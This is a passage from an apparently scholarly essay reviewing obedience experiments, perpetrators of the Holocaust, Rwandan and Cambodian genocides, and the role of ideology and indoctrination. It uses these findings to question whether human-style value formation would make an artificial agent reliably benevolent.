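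Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) avoided the selection problem by giving different participants different prods from the start. Appeals to science kept participants going better than orders did. But the participants were only applying unpleasant adjectives to groups of people online, and Grzyb and Dolinski object that this involved no victim and no real pressure. The test that had a convincing victim has a biased sample, so neither test avoids both problems.

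Other evidence for engaged followership is similarly mixed. Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, asked psychologists and students to read descriptions of Milgram's versions and estimate how much participants would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where they estimated more identification with the experimenter. But these were outsiders' guesses, and for one of the versions with the most obedience, the psychologists guessed that participants would identify more with the learner. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, described an online task as either neuroscience or social science, expecting people to work harder for the more prestigious field. People did so in two studies but not in a third. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite a 2025 experiment in which people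 obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test, even though that is not a noble cause.

Embarrassment may account for much of what both theories try to explain. To stop, a participant usually had to defy the experimenter to his face and imply that the experimenter was doing something monstrous. Künstler compared Milgram's versions of the experiment and found that an average of about 55% of participants went to the end when stopping required a confrontation, and about 11% when it didn't. A participant could therefore have kept giving shocks to avoid an awkward scene, without surrendering his will or believing in the science.

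The evidence rules out the idea that people do whatever an authority orders, but it does not establish that participants continued mainly because they believed in the project. Different participants probably had different reasons, and the results count against the second premise whichever reasons they had. On Milgram's account, an authority can stop a person's concern from guiding his actions, while on Haslam and Reicher's, a person can remain idealistic throughout and do harm for the sake of the ideal. The possibility Haslam and Reicher describe matters more for designing machines, because making an agent less obedient would do nothing to prevent it.

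### Two mock prisons

In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. Some guards humiliated the prisoners so badly that he stopped the experiment after six days. Zimbardo concluded that brutality was a natural consequence of wearing a guard's uniform and having a guard's power. Random assignment seemed to rule out that cruel people had chosen to be guards.

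The Stanford Prison Experiment could not rule out the influence of the staff who ran the prison. Haslam and Reicher report from a recording of the guards' briefing that Zimbardo told them they could create fear and "a notion of arbitrariness". For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier examined the archives and found that the staff had given the guards rules and detailed instructions, that the guards knew what results the experimenters wanted, and that some thought they were assistants, not subjects. According to Lönnqvist, the methods the staff suggested included blindfolds and strip searches.

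The experiment is therefore very poor evidence that a role alone makes people cruel. It is better evidence that some young men will mistreat others when respected researchers indicate that doing so would be useful. Even then, not all the guards were brutal, and the worst improvised well beyond their instructions.

Haslam and Reicher ran their own mock prison with the BBC, again assigning men at random, but they did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards never formed a confident group, but the prisoners did, and they overthrew the guards' authority and set up a more equal system. This part supports a cheerful view of human nature, and Lönnqvist's summary ends there. But the new system disappointed people, and a committed group began planning a harsher hierarchy than the original because they had come to think that a tyranny would work better. Nobody had ordered them to do this or given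 them the part to play.

The BBC study also has weaknesses, since it observed a single small group performing for television cameras, and its organisers later used it to support their own theory. It is still a counterexample to Zimbardo's claim that a guard's uniform is enough to make people aggressive, and it shows tyranny gaining support among people who had recently rebelled against a milder form of authority.

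### What orders do to the person who follows them

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar replaced Milgram's deception with real but mild harm. In an experiment with Christensen and colleagues (2016), pairs of volunteers took turns as agent and victim. The agent could earn a few pence by giving the victim a slightly painful shock or taking the victim's money. In some rounds the agent chose freely, and in others the experimenter gave an order. This design removes the doubt about whether participants believed the shocks were real, because the victim felt them and the agent had felt them too.

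Caspar's team wanted to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, without relying entirely on self-report. Each key press produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and the agent estimated the delay. People usually perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they act voluntarily than when something else moves their hand. Agents judged the gap to be longer when they followed orders than when they chose freely, which suggests they felt less agency under orders.

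In a brain-imaging study, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2020) found that regions which normally respond to another person's pain were less active when agents delivered a shock under orders. The agents also judged these shocks to be less painful, even though the intensity was the same.

These findings give some support to Milgram's account, since his critics had suggested that ceding responsibility was just an excuse people offered afterwards. Taking orders seems to change how an action feels at the time. But the changes are partial, and an average can hide people who still feel largely responsible under orders. Misjudging a delay by some milliseconds is also very different from losing one's conscience. Later experiments have therefore concentrated on refusal. In *When the brain says "No!"*, the experimenter told agents to send a shock in 80 trials of each run and not to send one in another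 40, and agents could disobey either instruction. Obedience is harder to isolate in this design because each shock earned agents five cents, so someone who complied might have wanted the money.

### From the laboratory to atrocity

Milgram thought his results applied outside the laboratory. In 1979 he said on television that any medium-sized American town could supply enough staff for a system of death camps. Mastroianni replies in *Obedience in Perspective* that if destructive obedience were so easy to produce, we would expect to see far more of it outside psychology departments.

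His main objection is that obedience is too narrow an explanation of the Holocaust. Some perpetrators followed orders reluctantly and may have resembled Milgram's participants. But no one was prodding the economists who planned the starvation of millions, or the ordinary people who looted the homes of neighbours whom the police had taken away. Many who took part in the killing acted from ambition, greed or conviction, often without obvious pressure.

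Mastroianni also compares two countries under German occupation. Most Italian Jews survived and most Dutch Jews did not, which he takes as a sign that a society's history and culture can matter more than the immediate situation. The comparison is imperfect because the Germans had occupied the Netherlands for more than three years before they occupied Italy. But it identifies an influence that Milgram's design could not measure, since he studied people from one society for about an hour each. He could vary where the experimenter stood but not what the participants had learned to believe about the learner.

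Milgram's laboratory differed from a massacre in ways that could have made obedience either more or less likely. His participants had no grudge against the learner, which could have made them less willing to hurt him. But they also had little time to think or consult anyone, and they could tell themselves that a university would prevent serious injury. A man in a firing squad can see that his victims are dead, and if he returns the next day he knows what he will be asked to do. Some people refuse even then, as a number of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 did when their unit shot Jews in occupied Poland. The 62.5% obedience rate at Yale therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people would join in a genocide, because it could be too high or too low.

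Hour-long laboratory experiments can show that small, morally irrelevant changes in circumstances alter what many ordinary people are willing to do to a stranger. This casts doubt on whether ordinary value formation makes people reliably benevolent across situations. The experiments cannot show how people come to want to harm others in the first place. Mastroianni thinks this takes years, as a person grows up in a culture that teaches elaborate justifications for the harm, and someone who has absorbed those justifications may do it without being ordered to.

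## Ordinary people among the perpetrators of mass killing

*The Complexity of Evil* (Williams 2014) reviews research on several genocides, which has produced a consensus that most of the killers were ordinary people. "Ordinary" can mean that they had no mental disorder, that cruelty was not why they joined or were chosen, or that they were typical of the population they came from.

Perpetrators can be sane without being typical of the population. A man who joins a death squad because he enjoys violence may be sane, but he has selected himself for the work. A unit of conscripts may include nobody chosen for cruelty and still be untypical, since conscripts are usually all men. Perpetrators count as ordinary if they have no mental disorder and no record of unusual cruelty. Whether they are also typical matters when we infer what other people would have done in their place.

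### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The best-known case is a unit of nearly 500 German policemen who served in occupied Poland. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed its history from its members' postwar interrogations. In *Ordinary Men*, a chapter from his 1992 book, Browning (2024) describes the rank and file as middle-aged, mostly working-class conscripts from Hamburg. Few had ever seen combat. They had grown up before the Nazis took power in 1933, so they had learned moral standards other than the Nazis' own. The regime used them because it had no better unit to spare for work behind the lines. They were not perfectly typical, since a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, a high proportion for working-class men. Browning suspects that the police preferred politically reliable reservists, but no document proves it.

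In July 1942, the battalion received orders to round up the 1,800 Jews of the village of Józefów. According to SuperSummary's *Ordinary Men*, a study guide to the book, the men were to send Jews fit for labour to a camp and shoot the women, children and elderly. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he explained this, then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. According to Browning's account, quoted in another guide, LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, Otto-Julius Schimke stepped forward first, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp cut the captain off, and ten or twelve others then joined Schimke.

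More men found ways out once the shooting had begun. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the battalion refused or avoided killing, which means 80 to 90% killed. Almost all of them were horrified at first. Over the following months, they shot the Jews of other villages, searched the countryside for people in hiding, and forced many more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. By Browning's count, the battalion took part in shooting at least 38,000 people and deported at least 45,000. Most of the 38,000 died in two massacres in November 1943, where the battalion stood guard while other police did the shooting.

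Nothing terrible happened to those who refused. Trapp protected them, and his officers learned to ask for volunteers or pick men they knew were willing. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, who refused openly from the start, later asked for a transfer and went home to Hamburg. The battalion was not unusual in this. Browning writes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment defendants said they had feared.

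Refusing did hurt a man's standing with his comrades. The battalion had to carry out the shooting regardless, so a man who stepped out left the work to the others. He also implied that they were doing something shameful. Most refusers softened the insult by saying they were too weak, rather than too good, to kill, and put up with being called weaklings. Trapp was a feeble authority at Józefów and had practically invited his men to disobey, but they still had to live with one another. Browning therefore gives conformity a larger role than obedience.

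Many of the men who stayed made small compromises. Some aimed to miss, and others shot nobody on patrol unless a zealous comrade was watching, or carried infants to the assembly point instead of shooting them on the spot. Their concern for the victims remained, but it rarely saved anyone. Even Buchmann once led his men to a shooting, when Trapp was away and the local Security Police ordered it.

### Ordinary men or ordinary Germans

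The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same interrogations and concluded that the men had killed because they thought it right. At a symposium published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he argued that German culture had taught most Germans, long before Hitler, that Jews were a powerful and malevolent race whose influence Germany had to eliminate. In his view, the killers shared this belief and so saw the extermination as just and necessary.

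Goldhagen pointed to conduct that neither orders nor peer pressure seems to explain. One member of the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Other members ordered copies of photographs of the killings as souvenirs. Goldhagen's most striking example is a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

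Both historians accept that the perpetrators were ordinary and that nobody forced them to kill. They disagree about which population the men were typical of. Browning argues that the pressures on the battalion exist in every modern society, so other groups of men might have done the same. Goldhagen argues that the killers were representative of Germans of their time, and infers that the vast majority of Germans were prepared to kill Jews. He says that orders to kill the people of Denmark would not have worked.

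In an afterword to the 1998 edition of his book, Browning replied that Germans under the same regime had killed other groups in enormous numbers. Williams's book *The Complexity of Evil* (2020) puts the death toll at 3.3 million for Soviet prisoners of war and 70,000 to 80,000 for disabled people. Those killings cannot have required a unique hatred of Jews. Goldhagen had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that the medical staff who murdered disabled patients did not torture them, whereas cruelty to Jews was almost universal. Browning also noted that the battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German culture. The surviving testimony is thin, but it does not suggest that they behaved differently.

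The police training materials are consistent with both Browning's and Goldhagen's accounts. Browning found that about 200 issues of ideological circulars contained little about Jews and nothing to prepare policemen to shoot women and children. He takes this as evidence that indoctrination did not turn the men into killers. But if they already held the beliefs Goldhagen attributes to them, they needed no preparation. Their horror at Józefów fits Browning's account better, though people can be revolted by a task they think necessary.

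Goldhagen is persuasive about how the Helmbrechts guards chose their victims, but not about what most Germans would have done. That inference requires a representative sample of Germans and the same motive in every perpetrator. Neither his account nor Browning's supports the template argument. If Goldhagen is right, ordinary upbringing in one society gave millions of people values that made murder seem like a duty. If Browning is right, men who had learned better values killed anyway, mostly to avoid standing apart from their comrades.

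### Eichmann and the banality of evil

Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial and found him "terribly and terrifyingly normal". She thought he had failed to think about what his work meant and had not been driven by hatred. She used the phrase "the banality of evil" to mean that people can commit monstrous acts without monstrous motives.

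Later evidence suggests that Arendt misjudged Eichmann. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the philosopher Bettina Stangneth examined what he wrote and said in Argentina during the 1950s, before Israeli agents caught him. In recorded conversations with a circle of Nazi sympathisers, he took pride in his work and regretted that the extermination had been incomplete. Stangneth concluded that he was a committed Nazi who pretended to be a harmless official to save his life. He may have exaggerated to impress his friends, but he also expressed the same views at length in texts he wrote on his own initiative.

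Eichmann was therefore sane, but he was not typical or randomly selected. He had joined the Nazi Party and the SS in 1932, before they came to power, and had risen through his zeal. Arendt's general claim does not depend on him, and Captain Hoffmann of Battalion 101, the officer who berated Schimke, is a better example of it. Hoffmann suffered stomach cramps that Browning attributes at least partly to the killings. He could have used his illness to get away, but he hid it from his superiors because he wanted to keep his command.

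### Neighbours as killers in Rwanda

In 1994, over about a hundred days, Hutu extremists in control of the Rwandan state organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Soldiers and militias did much of the killing, but they also recruited large numbers of Hutu civilians, who hunted their neighbours with machetes and clubs. Nobody knew how many people had taken part. Some officials put the number at three million, more than the entire adult Hutu population.

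The death toll in the Rwandan genocide doesn't show how many people took part in the killing. As Human Rights Watch points out, a soldier with a machine gun might have killed hundreds of people, while elsewhere a whole group with clubs killed one. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) instead estimates the number starting from the size of the groups that attacked. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, picking them at random where he could from those who had confessed and been sentenced. He counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, even if that person struck no blow, but left out people who had only looted.

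Attacks involved an average of 22 people from each *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government. Straus estimated that the genocide reached 133 communes with about 44 cellules each, or 5,852 in total, which gives 128,744 attackers. Because the groups' membership changed from day to day, he raised the average to 30 to 35 people per cellule, then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen. After a small reduction for areas that had few Tutsi or fell quickly to the rebel army, he arrived at 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators. Straus acknowledges that the estimate relies partly on informed guesses, but each step can be corrected.

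Some of these people killed more than others. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. For illustration, Straus assumes that 180,000 civilians killed at that rate and that another 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots accounted for the rest of 500,000 deaths. On those assumptions, the civilians killed 126,000 people, about a quarter of the total, and the others killed nearly 19 people each. A small minority probably did most of the killing, but they depended on a much larger number of people to surround, search and intimidate.

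Omar McDoom, another political scientist, compared Rwandans who took part with Rwandans who did not. As Williams reports, the two groups had similar levels of education and religious backgrounds. The perpetrators were no more prejudiced against Tutsi and felt no more threatened. Lee Ann Fujii likewise found that perpetrators were as likely as others to have Tutsi friends, neighbours or relatives. The main difference was that most perpetrators were men.

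They did differ in whom they knew and where they lived. In later work that Williams cites, McDoom found that a man was more likely to be drawn in the closer he was, socially and geographically, to local leaders and to people who were already killing. This makes it hard to identify potential killers from their character, since a decent man who lived next door to an organiser was at greater risk than a bigot who lived farther away.

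### Killing under threat in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. Between 1.7 and 2.2 million of the country's approximately 7.9 million people died, roughly half of them by violence and the rest from hunger, overwork and disease. Timothy Williams interviewed 58 former members of the movement in ten provinces, most of whom were farmers by then. They were about 23 on average when the regime took power, and one had been conscripted at 12.

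Many Khmer Rouge members had good reason to fear for their lives, since more than half of them died in the regime's purges. One man, whom Williams calls Chandara, had been a student when he served in a militia that fought for the previous government. When the Khmer Rouge began killing people with that past, he joined their local militia in a district where nobody knew him. He described this as entering a "tiger zone" in which he had to become a tiger himself. His unit arrested former officials and suspected traitors on the principle that arresting innocent people was better than letting an enemy go.

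Cambodia is therefore weak evidence about what people will do without coercion, although Chandara was not coerced in the usual sense. He volunteered for a unit that hunted people like himself because it was the safest place to hide. Fear can overcome concern for others even without a direct threat, and a frightened recruit may have to be especially zealous to avoid suspicion.

### How many people take part

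Most people in these societies did not kill anyone. Straus's estimate is equivalent to 7 or 8% of Hutu adults aged 18 to 54, and 14 to 17% of the men. For the Holocaust, Goldhagen cites a German justice centre's catalogue of more than 333,000 people who served in camps, ghettos, execution squads and other institutions of killing. Some of them were not German, and the list misses many soldiers who shot civilians. Greater Germany had roughly 55 million adults, so 333,000 people would be about 0.6% of that population, and even a million would be less than 2%. Williams's interviews can't be used to calculate a rate for Cambodia because he sought out former Khmer Rouge members, but he notes that the regime's security system carried out almost all the violent killing, which suggests that only a minority of Cambodians killed.

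| Population | Estimated share who took part |
|---|---|
| Men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 | 80–90% |
| Hutu men aged 18 to 54 in Rwanda | 14–17% |
| All Hutu adults aged 18 to 54 in Rwanda | 7–8% |
| Adults in Greater Germany | probably under 2% |

The low participation rates are less reassuring than they look, because many people lacked the opportunity to take part. The participation rate is the share of people who face a demand to take part multiplied by the share of that group who comply. If every Hutu man had faced such a demand, Straus's figures would mean that about five in six refused or escaped it. If only one in five had faced it, and four in five of those men had complied, the participation rate would be 16%, within the range Straus found. McDoom's finding that recruitment followed personal contacts suggests that many men were never seriously asked.

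Battalion 101 is important because nearly everyone in it faced the demand to kill, and we have a rough estimate of how many complied: 80 to 90%. But it was a single unit of men under military discipline in a foreign country at war, so we can't assume that the same share of Hamburg's adults would have shot their own neighbours if asked.

### What the killers' testimony is worth

Almost everything we know about perpetrators' motives comes from people with reasons to lie. The policemen of Battalion 101 were talking to prosecutors, and under West German law racial hatred was one of the base motives that could make a killing murder. Admitting to it was dangerous, so the interrogations probably understate racial hatred as a motive. They may also overstate how many men refused to shoot, since claiming not to have shot was the best defence. Sympathy for old comrades could distort the record too.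 Buchmann said that he was able to refuse because he had a business to return to and no police career to protect, but Browning suspects that he stressed this to avoid condemning the others.

Goldhagen set aside self-serving statements that had no other support. Browning objected that this excludes most of the evidence of reluctance and so predetermines the conclusion. He has a point, but taking the men at their word would predetermine the opposite conclusion. Admissions of peer pressure are somewhat more credible, because a defendant gains less from saying he feared his friends' contempt than from saying he had no choice.

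Straus tried to reduce the incentive to lie by interviewing only prisoners who had already been sentenced. But Rwandan law offered shorter sentences to those who confessed, and many of the worst killers had died, fled abroad or refused to admit anything. Straus trusts the prisoners' estimates of group size more than their accounts of their motives. Williams interviewed Cambodians about events nearly forty years earlier. He usually asked why others in their units had been violent, so that they could answer without incriminating themselves. Some were no doubt describing their own motives, but he could not tell which.

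Even honest testimony can mislead if it comes only from those who took part. If 80% of killers say they were afraid, but 80% of their neighbours who killed no one were equally afraid, fear doesn't explain why some killed and others didn't. Williams warns against drawing conclusions from participants alone, and McDoom avoided this by including people who had not killed. His results do not show that fear and prejudice were unimportant, though. A feeling that nearly everyone shares can still be the reason one man killed, if his neighbour felt the same but was never recruited.

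### Motives, and how they change

No single motive explains why people took part. Conformity was probably the most important one at Józefów, and fear for one's own life was much more important in Cambodia. Some people killed for a victim's property or, like Hoffmann, for their careers. Others wanted respect for being tough, or enjoyed having power over people. Some Rwandans told McDoom that people had killed out of anger at the assassination of their president, and many Hutu feared the Tutsi-led rebel army. In every case, some perpetrators were sincere believers. The political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that belief could also influence people who were not fanatics, by making the killing seem permissible when they had some other reason to take part.

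Williams argues that any one of these motives can lead someone to take part, although none makes it inevitable. Most of them, such as wanting to be loyal to friends, keep a job and stay safe, are common in everyday life, where they usually do little harm and can make someone a good colleague. A designer therefore could not make human-like motives safe just by removing sadism.

A person's motives may also change over time. In *The Roots of Evil* (1989), the psychologist Ervin Staub argues that people who do a small harm, such as boycotting a shop or shunning a neighbour, usually want to go on thinking of themselves as good, and can do so by deciding that the victim deserved it. Their lower opinion of the victim then makes a slightly worse act easier to justify. Institutions and laws change to match, and bystanders who say nothing make the new conduct look normal. Staub thinks helping can work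 in the same way, so that a person who begins with small kindnesses comes to care more about those he has helped.

German policy towards the Jews escalated in stages. The regime first removed them from professions and stripped them of citizenship, then attacked their homes and businesses in 1938, and began mass deportations in 1941. Williams notes that many Germans disliked the open violence of 1938, but few objected publicly. Individuals also changed gradually. Lieutenant Gnade of Battalion 101 once hurried his men away from Minsk to keep them out of a massacre, and later became the battalion's most sadistic killer. Browning concludes that the men's brutality was an effect of their killing and not its original cause.

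Staub's account of gradual escalation is weaker at explaining how such people begin. The policemen at Józefów learned of their task that morning and shot people at close range the same day, without working up to it through minor cruelties. Years of propaganda and discrimination had prepared German society for the murder of the Jews, but for each policeman the step was still enormous and sudden. Staub's account better explains why so many of them later volunteered.

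Value formation evidently continues in adulthood, and a person's own conduct helps shape it. The men of Battalion 101 arrived in Poland with moral standards that conflicted with what they did there, and many resolved the conflict by changing their standards. An artificial agent that learned its values in a human way might do the same after its first serious wrong, and so become less likely to recognise the next one.

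## Ideology: learned beliefs that make killing seem right

Browning and Goldhagen disagreed about whether the men of Battalion 101 believed in what they were doing. Killers who do believe may have learned whom to fear and what duty required from parents, teachers and newspapers, as everyone does, and then acted on it. In that case the atrocity came from value formation working normally on bad content. That would weaken the template argument. A designer might find a fault in the process and leave it out of the copy, but if the process absorbs good and bad content equally well, the copy's safety would depend on the content it was given.

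### What an ideology is

An ideology is a shared set of political beliefs and values through which people interpret events and justify action. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, uses the term broadly, counting conservatism, environmentalism and feminism as ideologies along with Nazism, and thinks that people generally need an ideology to make sense of politics. An ideology includes factual beliefs about matters such as who caused a defeat or who is plotting with the enemy, and these may matter more than its ideals.

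Ideology is distinct from hatred, fanaticism and propaganda. Hatred is a feeling towards a group, and an official who doesn't feel it can still believe that a minority is dangerous and that the state must remove it. Fanaticism is a degree of commitment, and a person can hold even a murderous ideology half-heartedly. Propaganda is one way an ideology spreads, but people also pick it up in classrooms and from gossip.

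Under such a broad definition, every mass killing involves an ideology, because every political act does. The claim worth testing is that particular beliefs held before the killing helped cause it.

### Believers, opportunists and everyone else

One school of thought holds that true believers drive mass killing. After the Second World War, writers such as Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Hannah Arendt associated the danger with totalitarian ideologies that promised to remake society. Goldhagen's account of the Holocaust is the most emphatic later version of this view. Some testimony supports the view. Leader Maynard (2014), in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, quotes a former member of a Nazi police battalion who had believed that all Jews were criminals and had caused Germany's decline. He said the idea of evading an order to kill them never entered his mind.

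But researchers have found few such devotees among ordinary killers, and the Rwandan perpetrators McDoom studied were no more prejudiced than their neighbours. Governments with no plan to remake society have also killed civilians in enormous numbers, as Britain and the United States did when they bombed German and Japanese cities.

Sceptics think ideology is mostly a pretext. Some see mass killing as a brutal strategy that any government might adopt to win a war, keep power or seize wealth. Others emphasise orders, routine and peer pressure, which can make people kill regardless of their beliefs. Sceptics can point out that mass killings usually happen during wars and political crises, and that extreme ideologies also flourish in hard times, so the ideology may be a symptom of the crisis rather than a cause of the killing.

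Mass killing is often a poor strategy, which is a problem for the strategic version. In Guatemala, the army's massacres of Maya villagers drove many survivors to join the guerrillas. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany invaded four years later. These mistakes don't prove that ideology was at work, since frightened leaders can blunder for other reasons. Leader Maynard draws a better argument from the Armenian genocide of 1915–17. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia, but the vast majority of Armenians did not, and other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. He argues that the Ottoman leadership differed in how it understood Armenians and the security of the state. The empires also differed in other ways, so the comparison supports his argument but doesn't settle it.

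His own view takes something from both schools. He thinks that mass killing is an extreme form of ordinary security politics, in which leaders and followers apply familiar ideas about self-defence, punishment and military necessity to civilians. Those who take part need not believe in these ideas equally:

- Sincere believers, who are commoner among leaders, kill because they think the victims' deaths are necessary.
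- Half-committed participants have other motives, such as a career or loyalty to friends, but accept enough of the justification to feel that what they are doing is allowed.
- Merely compliant participants may not believe it at all. They act as though they do because their institutions and neighbours expect it.

Ideology helps explain the actions of even the last group, whom sceptics usually cite as evidence that it doesn't matter. A man who doubts that his Tutsi neighbours are traitors may join the patrol only because the other men have. Peer pressure explains why he joins them, but not why they are hunting Tutsi. To explain that, we need to know what enough of the influential people around him believe, or pretend to believe.

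Ideology can also influence people both before and after they kill. It may give someone a motive to kill, make killing seem permissible when the motive is something else, or help the killer live with it afterwards. Leader Maynard points out that even an excuse invented afterwards can cause further deaths, because most atrocities are long campaigns. A policeman who has found a way to justify one day's shooting is easier to send out again the next day.

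This account fits Battalion 101 better than Goldhagen's does because it allows for men who were horrified, conformed anyway and later came to accept what they were doing. Its weakness is the evidence for causation. Leader Maynard examined four cases in detail (Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing, Guatemala and Rwanda), and mass killing occurred in all of them. He also discusses countries that avoided it, but he doesn't give any of them a full case study, so it is hard to tell how often the same ideas circulate without anyone acting on them. He accepts that his argument is an inference to the most plausible explanation, not a proof.

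### How the justifications work

In his 2014 article, Leader Maynard identified six ways in which ideologies justify killing. One is dehumanisation, which portrays victims as less than human. He later widened this category to include any denial that victims belong to the same community as their killers. The other five ways of justifying killing do not require such a denial.

**Threat.** Killers often see harmless people as dangerous. A Rwandan army memorandum described the enemy as Tutsi "inside or outside the country" who wanted to retake power by any means, including arms. The wording referred to extremists, but it made a Tutsi farmer easy to treat as part of the rebel army, so that killing him could seem like self-defence.

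**Guilt.** Accusers blame a whole group for a real or imaginary crime, which makes killing its members look like punishment. Some Hutu killers recalled thinking that all Tutsi were at fault for their constant troubles. Few people can check such an accusation themselves, and hearing it from everyone they know can make it seem established.

**No alternative.** Leaders present the killing as forced on them by circumstances or by history. Martin Bormann, one of the most powerful Nazi officials, claimed that nations were locked in a struggle for existence whether they liked it or not. If that were true, nobody would have chosen the killing and nobody would be to blame for it. Leader Maynard calls this deagentification, because it leaves out the killers' decisions.

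Some ideologies treat killing as a test of character and reluctance as a vice. Soviet officials told party members to throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window" and beat down the kulaks, the supposedly rich peasants the regime was persecuting. A person who accepts such language can see his own sympathy as a temptation and be proud of resisting it.

**Future benefits.** People weigh deaths that are certain against an enormous future good, and don't allow for the chance that the good never comes. One Soviet citizen remembered being convinced that the Five-Year Plans would create a communist society, and being "ready for any sacrifice" to achieve it.

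Simple arithmetic shows what goes wrong in the last case. Suppose a policy will certainly kill *D* people and has a probability *p* of saving *B* others. Judged by expected lives alone, it does more good than harm only if *pB* is greater than *D*. If 10,000 people will die and the policy might save a million, *p* must be above 1%. Someone who treats success as certain sets *p* at 1 and approves the policy, even if the true figure is 0.1% and the policy would kill 10,000 people to save an average of 1,000. Even with an honest estimate of 0.1%, the policy passes the test if the promised benefit is a billion lives, so anyone who can exaggerate the benefit freely can justify almost anything. The calculation also assumes that killing some people to save others is acceptable whenever it saves more lives on average, which many moral philosophers deny.

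### Ordinary morality and false beliefs

Someone with false beliefs about who is dangerous can conclude from a respectable principle such as self-defence that killing is right. Leader Maynard argues that a sudden turn to violence is more likely to come from new factual beliefs than from new values, because people's values change slowly while their beliefs about events can change fast.

Supporters of the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, illustrate this. In 2017, the violence included many killings and mass expulsions. One local administrator, whose village did not admit Muslims, had never met a Muslim but thanked Facebook for giving him "the true information". A woman who worked for a nationalist organisation said that Muslims were taught to kill, and that she wanted to warn people because she did not want to see "our Buddhists suffer". If she was sincere, she supported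 the persecution of the Rohingya partly out of real concern for Buddhists.

Neither of them had to be unusually gullible, because almost everything anyone knows about politics comes from other people. Leader Maynard, following work in the theory of knowledge, calls this epistemic dependence. A child could hardly learn anything without trusting her teachers, and if she believes her teacher about the shape of the Earth, she has no special faculty to warn her when the same teacher describes a supposed Jewish conspiracy.

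False factual beliefs don't fully explain the killing, though. Even if most Tutsi men had been rebels, that would not have justified killing a baby. To think it did, a person must also believe that a whole people is guilty or dangerous, which is a moral mistake as well as a factual one. People may also adopt a belief because it flatters them or calms their fears, so the learner sometimes contributes to what is bad in these beliefs.

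### Measuring indoctrination

Historical examples can show that killers repeated what they had heard, but not that hearing it changed them. Economists have tried to measure the effect by comparing people who heard more of a message with people who heard less.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) studied Germans who had grown up under the Nazi regime. It used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. Voigtländer and Voth classed respondents as committed anti-Semites if they answered at least 6 out of 7 on each of three hostile questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. After adjustment for characteristics such as education, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. The gap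 was still 3.9 points when the comparison included only people born before 1950.

The effect was larger in places where anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. The local number of radios, cinema seats or Nazi Party members made no detectable difference. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations, which reached children everywhere, produced most of the effect, and that they were most effective where children's families and neighbours already held similar views.

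That inference is reasonable, but the design cannot isolate the effect of schooling. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation at a particular age, and there was no group of German children untouched by the regime to compare them with. The results for people born in the 1920s also complicate the inference. They held more negative views of Jews on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. As some evidence for this, they found that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity.

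Children absorbed enough hatred that it was still measurable half a century after the regime fell, despite everything they had learned since. Yet about nine in ten of those born in the 1930s did not meet the strict definition in old age. We cannot tell how many would have met it in 1945, because some may have hidden their views from the interviewer and others may have abandoned them. We also cannot tell from survey answers who would have killed.

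*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) provides evidence about behaviour at the time. German radio carried little politics until 1929, then supported the democratic government and gave the Nazis no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, it switched to Nazi propaganda. The team estimated signal strength in each district from the position and power of the transmitters, and compared districts with better and worse reception as the content changed.

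Radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents controlled it and helped them afterwards. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won about 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The 1933 gain came from only five weeks of Nazi-controlled broadcasts. Later in the decade, an increase of one standard deviation in signal strength was associated with 21% more deportations of Jews to concentration camps. Most deportations in this period followed denunciations by ordinary Germans.

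These averages combine opposite effects. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the team identified partly by pogroms during the Black Death, propaganda increased denunciations and hostile letters to a Nazi newspaper. Where there had been a sizeable Jewish community but little anti-Semitism, it reduced them. If radio had only signalled that people could now attack Jews with impunity, it should not have made anyone less likely to do so. At least some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other.

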